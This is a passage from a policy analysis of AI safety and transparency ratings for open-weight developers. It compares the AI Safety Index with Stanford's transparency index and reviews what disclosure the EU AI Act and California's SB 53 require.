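| Meta | Muse Spark | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 0.88 | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.87 | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
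| Mistral | Large 3 | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth. Reviewers noted that it had run more tests, internally and with outside firms, though none for manipulation. The improvement is weak evidence about open models because Meta earned it with Muse Spark, not Llama.

The other four failed on risk assessment because the staff found almost nothing for reviewers to grade. The evidence sheets cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation, and most of these companies' entries read "Not Mentioned". Z.ai had published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in real software. The staff did not accept it as risk assessment because Z.ai presented it as a measure of ability. This seems a little strict, since a safety researcher could learn something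 from the score about the model's potential for misuse, but Z.ai did not draw any conclusion about risk from it.

On information sharing, none of the five publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a deployed model) or a detailed description of how its models should behave. Reviewers criticised Meta for its weak disclosure record and its opposition to safety regulation, but saw a change of attitude under its new leadership. Z.ai's chief executive had signed the superintelligence statement, and reviewers considered the company more open than its Chinese peers. Mistral had signed both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. Mistral still got a lower grade than Alibaba, partly because its leaders dismiss extreme risks.

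Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than DeepSeek largely because of the Current Harms category, in which both received a C- and DeepSeek a D-. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than expected and credited it with disclosing its model's tendencies to misbehave. Z.ai and Alibaba also received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

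### Companies that did not answer

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey. The institute recorded this under Information Sharing, but had no general rule for handling missing answers. For the quality of whistleblowing policies, its staff gave zero wherever they had no information, which left DeepSeek with 0.0 out of 10 and Alibaba and Mistral with 0.5. In other areas, reviewers had to decide how to interpret missing answers, and they differed. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

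Refusing to answer the survey seems to have done little direct harm to companies' grades. Alibaba and xAI received the same D for information sharing as Z.ai, which did answer. Answering probably helped Z.ai more in other areas. Z.ai reported that it could withdraw a model within twelve hours and had held an emergency drill, and the institute listed incident response among the company's strengths. However, Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions and received an F for governance.

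### Chinese regulation

American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies often follow government standards, including drafts. The institute therefore gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area and let them decide how much credit a company deserved for being subject to them.

For risk assessment, the staff found no binding national rules on the most severe risks, but they did find binding rules on other subjects. Chinese providers must file their algorithms with the authorities and carry out security assessments before deployment. A company could do a lot of work for these filings without any of it appearing in a public document.

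This approach is fairer than ignoring Chinese law, but it makes a company's duties hard to distinguish from its conduct. On incident reporting, the evidence for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai consists of the same two paragraphs about Chinese regulations and doesn't describe what any of them did. Mistral's entry reads "No information found", although the EU code it signed also requires companies to report serious incidents. The institute concedes that the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety.

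DeepSeek's grade is also partly out of date. The panel criticised the company for having no published safety framework, but DeepSeek has since published its risk policy.

### Whether the grading suits open developers

Mistral has the strongest grounds for rejecting the institute's approach, because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, disputes one of the main premises. He has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and argued that large companies use them to lobby for rules that shut out smaller rivals. In his view, the greatest near-term danger is AI's influence on how people think and vote. The institute defends grading existential safety separately by citing leading researchers who consider planning for such risks urgent. It also applies the same absolute standards to companies of every size and country.

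The disagreement over existential risk does not explain Mistral's last place. Its six area scores add up to about 2.0, so even if it scored zero on existential safety, removing that area would raise its average only to about 0.4, which is still an F. DeepSeek would stay ahead after the same change, even if its existential safety score was just below a D-. Mistral also did badly on ordinary safety benchmarks, which do not depend on any view about superintelligence.

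A better objection is that the indicators fit open weights poorly. One indicator covers whether a provider prevents fine-tuning from disabling a model's safeguards, which nobody can yet do reliably once the weights are public. But no indicator specifically covers filtering of training data or staged release, two of the more practical precautions for an open developer. The survey does include a question about whether companies fine-tuned their models for dangerous tasks before release. OpenAI answered that it had done so for gpt-oss but not for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private. This question therefore matters much more for some companies than others, and reviewers have to allow for that themselves.

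### Agreement with Stanford's ranking

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the 2025 edition of Stanford's Index. The table ranks them by total score in each, and d is the Stanford rank minus the panel rank.

| Company | Stanford rank | Panel rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
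| Meta | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 7 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| *Total* | | | | 18 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, summarises the agreement. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With n companies:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 108 / 504 = 0.79

This is fairly strong agreement, since two random orders would match this closely less than 3% of the time. But it comes mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which take the top three places in both rankings. When the other five are ranked among themselves, Σd² is 16 and ρ falls to 0.2. All the open-weight developers are in that group, so they trail the top three in both rankings, but the rankings provide very little evidence about which open-weight developer is best.

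DeepSeek accounts for half of the total of 18, and without it the correlation among the remaining seven would be 0.93. It did well in Stanford's ranking largely because it disclosed how it trained R1 and on what hardware. Companies get no credit for publishing that kind of information under any of the institute's 37 indicators. The two assessments of DeepSeek's safety are close, since it earned only two of the Index's ten points for risks and mitigations and failed the panel's risk assessment. DeepSeek placed fourth in Stanford's ranking, but with two fewer points it would have fallen behind Meta, and the correlation would have been 0.86.

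The two studies also assessed different models. Stanford scored flagships from May 2025, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and all eight companies had newer models by the time the panel met. But timing does not seem to explain the disagreement. The previous panel ranking, by the Future of Life Institute (2025), appeared in the same month as Stanford's. It did not include Mistral, but for the seven companies in both rankings, its correlation with Stanford's is 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the 2026 panel.

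The two studies' agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Both rely heavily on what companies publish or report about themselves, and the institute says it cannot verify those claims. The institute also uses two safety benchmarks from the Stanford centre that publishes the Index.

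## Whether scores and legal duties change what developers disclose

The Index's team wants to change companies' behaviour as well as measure it. The best evidence of influence comes from the 2024 edition, when companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. According to Wan and colleagues, every company also scored in 2023 released something new. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha, new information accounted for about half of their points. The new information mostly concerned the people who produce training data, the computing power used in training, and usage policies.

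Companies wrote these disclosures in response to the team's questions, so the disclosures are good evidence that direct requests produce answers. Some companies also set up internal procedures for compiling their reports. Of the sixteen companies that had promised the Biden administration to secure their models' weights, eleven had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. But in the 2025 Index, eight of thirteen companies described how they prevent theft, some for the first time because the team had asked.

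It is less clear whether the Index changes companies' habits. IBM and Writer raised their scores in 2025, and AI21 kept most of its earlier gain despite stricter questions. But all three sell mainly to businesses, which gave them a reason to disclose more even without the Index. AI21 also stopped disclosing several figures when it moved to its next model.

### Refusals and lost disclosures

The number of companies preparing reports fell from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025, all of which had taken part before. Of the seven that did not return, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI had been invited again. Wan and colleagues do not list the other three (Adept, Aleph Alpha and the StarCoder group) among the companies contacted in 2025. Four companies therefore probably declined or did not reply, and three were probably not invited again.

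Wan and colleagues name nine of the ten companies that took no part in the 2025 Index. Stability AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) did not reply, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. Several of these companies release important open-weight models, so their absence especially weakens the Index's coverage of open developers. Z.ai later answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, so a company that ignores one assessment may cooperate with another.

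The companies that explained why they stayed out cited a lack of time or relevance. Companies that the team did score also explained why they withheld particular facts. Anthropic's report describes the missing information as proprietary for 27 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons:

- Details of training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it.
- Figures on computing and architecture could reveal trade secrets.
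- The industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects.
- Total costs are confidential.

The trade secrets argument is plausible for a company competing at the frontier. The argument about environmental effects is weak, because Google could publish an estimate and explain its method, as Meta did for Llama 4's emissions. Security concerns don't always prevent disclosure, since Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both described their protections against theft well enough to earn the point.

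Some companies disclosed less about their new models than about their old ones. In 2024 Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose how it handles versions of its Nova models. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and Meta stopped giving the number of chips. These companies generally left their earlier disclosures in place but did not repeat them for new models, which suggests that the Index's effect can end when a company releases a new model.

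### What a fair test would need

Nobody knows what these companies would have disclosed without the Index. The Index has no comparison group, because the team chose prominent companies and published its questions. The ten companies that stayed out cannot serve as one, since they may have been less willing to disclose from the start. Copyright lawsuits, fiercer competition and new laws also affected companies over the same period.

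A trial could invite some companies at random and leave others out, then compare how their disclosures changed. But there are far too few companies. Among the nine scored in both 2024 and 2025, the changes in score had a standard deviation of about 21 points. With that much variation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, at the usual 5% significance level, would need this many companies in each group:

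n = 2 × (2.8 × 21 / 10)² ≈ 69

Assigning questions at random would be more practical. Researchers could write 200 indicators and ask each company about a different random half. When a company released its next model, researchers who didn't know which questions it had received could search its public documents for answers to all 200. If the company disclosed more on the questions it had received than on the others, the request probably made the difference. Using the next model's public documents would also test whether the effect lasts, and would exclude answers that appear only in a report to the Index.

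### Better information or better form-filling

In 2025 the team gave companies example disclosures for the first time and encouraged them to write complete answers instead of linking to other documents. The reports became longer and more alike, and IBM's followed the examples most closely.

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026), by Dunstan Allison-Hope and Sam Wallace, suggests a useful standard for judging such reports: a report should help a particular audience make a decision, and its information should be comparable, consistent, timely, clear and accurate. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

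IBM's reports do fairly well by this standard. A buyer can find a figure without searching a long technical report, and a common format makes it easier to compare companies. IBM also had substantial information to report, such as its costs. Its risk results are less useful because they come from an earlier version of Granite, and following the right format doesn't make information accurate or current.

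Much of the added text in other companies' reports has little value. Amazon and Google, for example, often state only that they do not disclose the information. An explicit refusal is slightly better than silence because readers know they haven't overlooked the information, but it doesn't help anyone choose a model. The examples therefore seem to have improved how companies present facts they were already willing to release, without making reluctant companies more open.

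### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly the same as foundation models. Most of the documentation it requires is not for the public. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes the European Commission as saying that developers must document certain information and give it to authorities or to companies that build on their models. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

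The Model Documentation Form, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, is a template for the private part of the documentation. It covers topics such as architecture, training, computing and energy use, and marks each item as intended for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing the answers. Of the five open-weight developers in the 2025 Index, IBM had signed the Code by the time the Index appeared, while AI21, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had not. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that Meta still had not signed. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, but can show compliance in another way.

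Free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to prepare documentation for authorities and downstream companies. To qualify for the exemption, according to a compliance guide by SAIG, the developer must publish the model's architecture and information on how to use it, as well as its parameters. A model under Apache 2.0 is a clear candidate if all of this is public, but Meta's Llama licence may not qualify because it restricts use.

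The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Chae and colleagues note that these are mainly models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Whether or not the weights are open, developers must test these models adversarially, assess and reduce risks, protect the models from cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the authorities.

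Every developer must have a copyright policy, even if its model is exempt from other duties. The policy must explain how the developer identifies and respects machine-readable notices from copyright holders who do not want others to mine their work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says it is unsettled which notices count and whether the policy must cover training outside the EU. The Act's introductory text says the policy must cover such training, which would matter a great deal to Chinese and American developers. Developers can keep the policy private, although the Code encourages them to publish a summary.

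### The public summary of training content

The training-content summary is the main document that the Act requires every developer to publish. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. Developers must use a template to describe the model, its data sources (including public datasets, licensed data, web scraping, user data and synthetic data) and how they processed the data.

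WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) confirms that the duty to publish a summary of training data covers models under open-source licences. A company that significantly modifies someone else's model has to report only on the data it added. Developers who continue training a released model must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change.

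The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries, but only for models already on the market when the duty began. These include Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and all the other flagship models in the 2025 Index, because the team chose flagships as of May 2025.

These dates have not changed, although the EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, in June, as Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports. They mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) does not list the documentation duties for general-purpose models among the main changes. At the end of July, the Commission confirmed that it would begin enforcing those duties on 2 August,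 according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

### An audit of the first summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026. They used search engines and AI search tools, and checked model repositories, company websites and technical reports. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Using an index of open-source models, they found four labelled summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

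Assessors scored each document on up to 242 questions, leaving out any that did not apply. Each answer earned 1, 0.5 or 0 points, multiplied by a weight for importance. The "transparency" score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the "usefulness" score covers whether readers can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
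| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The Phi-4 document left out whole sections. It answered a question about public data by stating that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document was not labelled as an AI Act summary, so Microsoft may not have intended it as one.

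The percentages are approximate. One person scored each document and a second reviewed the result with the first, whereas the Index's team members score independently. A high score also does not always mean that a developer disclosed a lot. Bria reported using only licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data.

The missing summaries matter more than the exact scores. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues argue that well-funded companies could easily do what small open-source teams had done. This is convincing for new models, but developers have extra time to comply for older ones, so a missing summary does not always break the law. Google and OpenAI told journalists that they were still working to understand the requirements.

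The audit suggests that a legal duty without enforcement had little effect on the largest developers in its first months. Enforcement may have a greater effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks about compliance. But Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives "more than thirty" as the total for these requests and others about safety combined. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission has not named the companies, but Arab 48 reported in October that some were Chinese and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

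### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires more public disclosure about risk but covers fewer models. Chae and colleagues give its threshold as 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. As enacted in 2025, the act has no exemption for open-weight models.

Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Their release reports must summarise how they assessed those risks, what they found and what role outside evaluators played. They may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. Reports of serious safety incidents go to a state emergency agency, and large developers also send it summaries of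 the risks from using their models internally.

Meta published its safety report on Muse Spark after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the law may have contributed to it. Llama 4 almost certainly falls below the threshold. Meta reported 7.38 million hours of training on H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats normally used for training:

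7.38 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations

This upper limit is about half of California's threshold. At a more realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, close to the EU's threshold. Because this total covers more than one version of Llama 4, outsiders cannot be sure whether the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to any of them. Outsiders know even less about most other models, because only IBM and Writer earned the Index's point for disclosing the computation used in training.

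### Which gaps the laws close

| Duty | Who must comply | What is public | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Developers of general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | Nothing required | Documentation for authorities and downstream companies |
| EU copyright policy | All developers of general-purpose models | Nothing required | The policy |
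| EU training-content summary | All developers of general-purpose models | The summary | Nothing |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Mainly developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Little required | Most risk assessments and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large companies | Release reports and, for large companies, a risk framework and summaries of assessments | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks |

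The EU's training-content summary could do the most to improve disclosure about data. On average, companies earned only 15% of the Index's points for data properties. The team designed its 2025 indicators to match the categories in the EU template, so the next edition should detect any improvement. But the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes the Act's aim that the summary be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Readers will learn from such a summary where the data came from, but not enough to rebuild the dataset.

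It will also reveal little about safety filtering. The template's questions about processing cover copyright restrictions and the removal of illegal content. A textbook on pathogens is usually legal, so a developer could complete the template without disclosing whether it had removed such books.

The gap in disclosure is larger for test results. The Index found that Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no risk results that met its criteria. Many open models are too small for either law's rules on severe risks. Where the EU's rules do apply, most of the results go to the regulator. California requires public summaries, but only about catastrophic risks, so its law doesn't cover bias or most privacy problems. Neither law specifically requires developers to publish how a model behaves after someone fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards.

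The laws will also change little in the ordinary model cards on Hugging Face. Most of those models are probably too limited, or too lightly modified from another model, to create a legal duty for the person who uploads them, so thousands of risk sections can stay unedited.

The EU's open-source exemption also creates a problem for companies that build on open models, because developers of exempt models do not have to give them the information about capabilities and limits that closed-model developers must provide.
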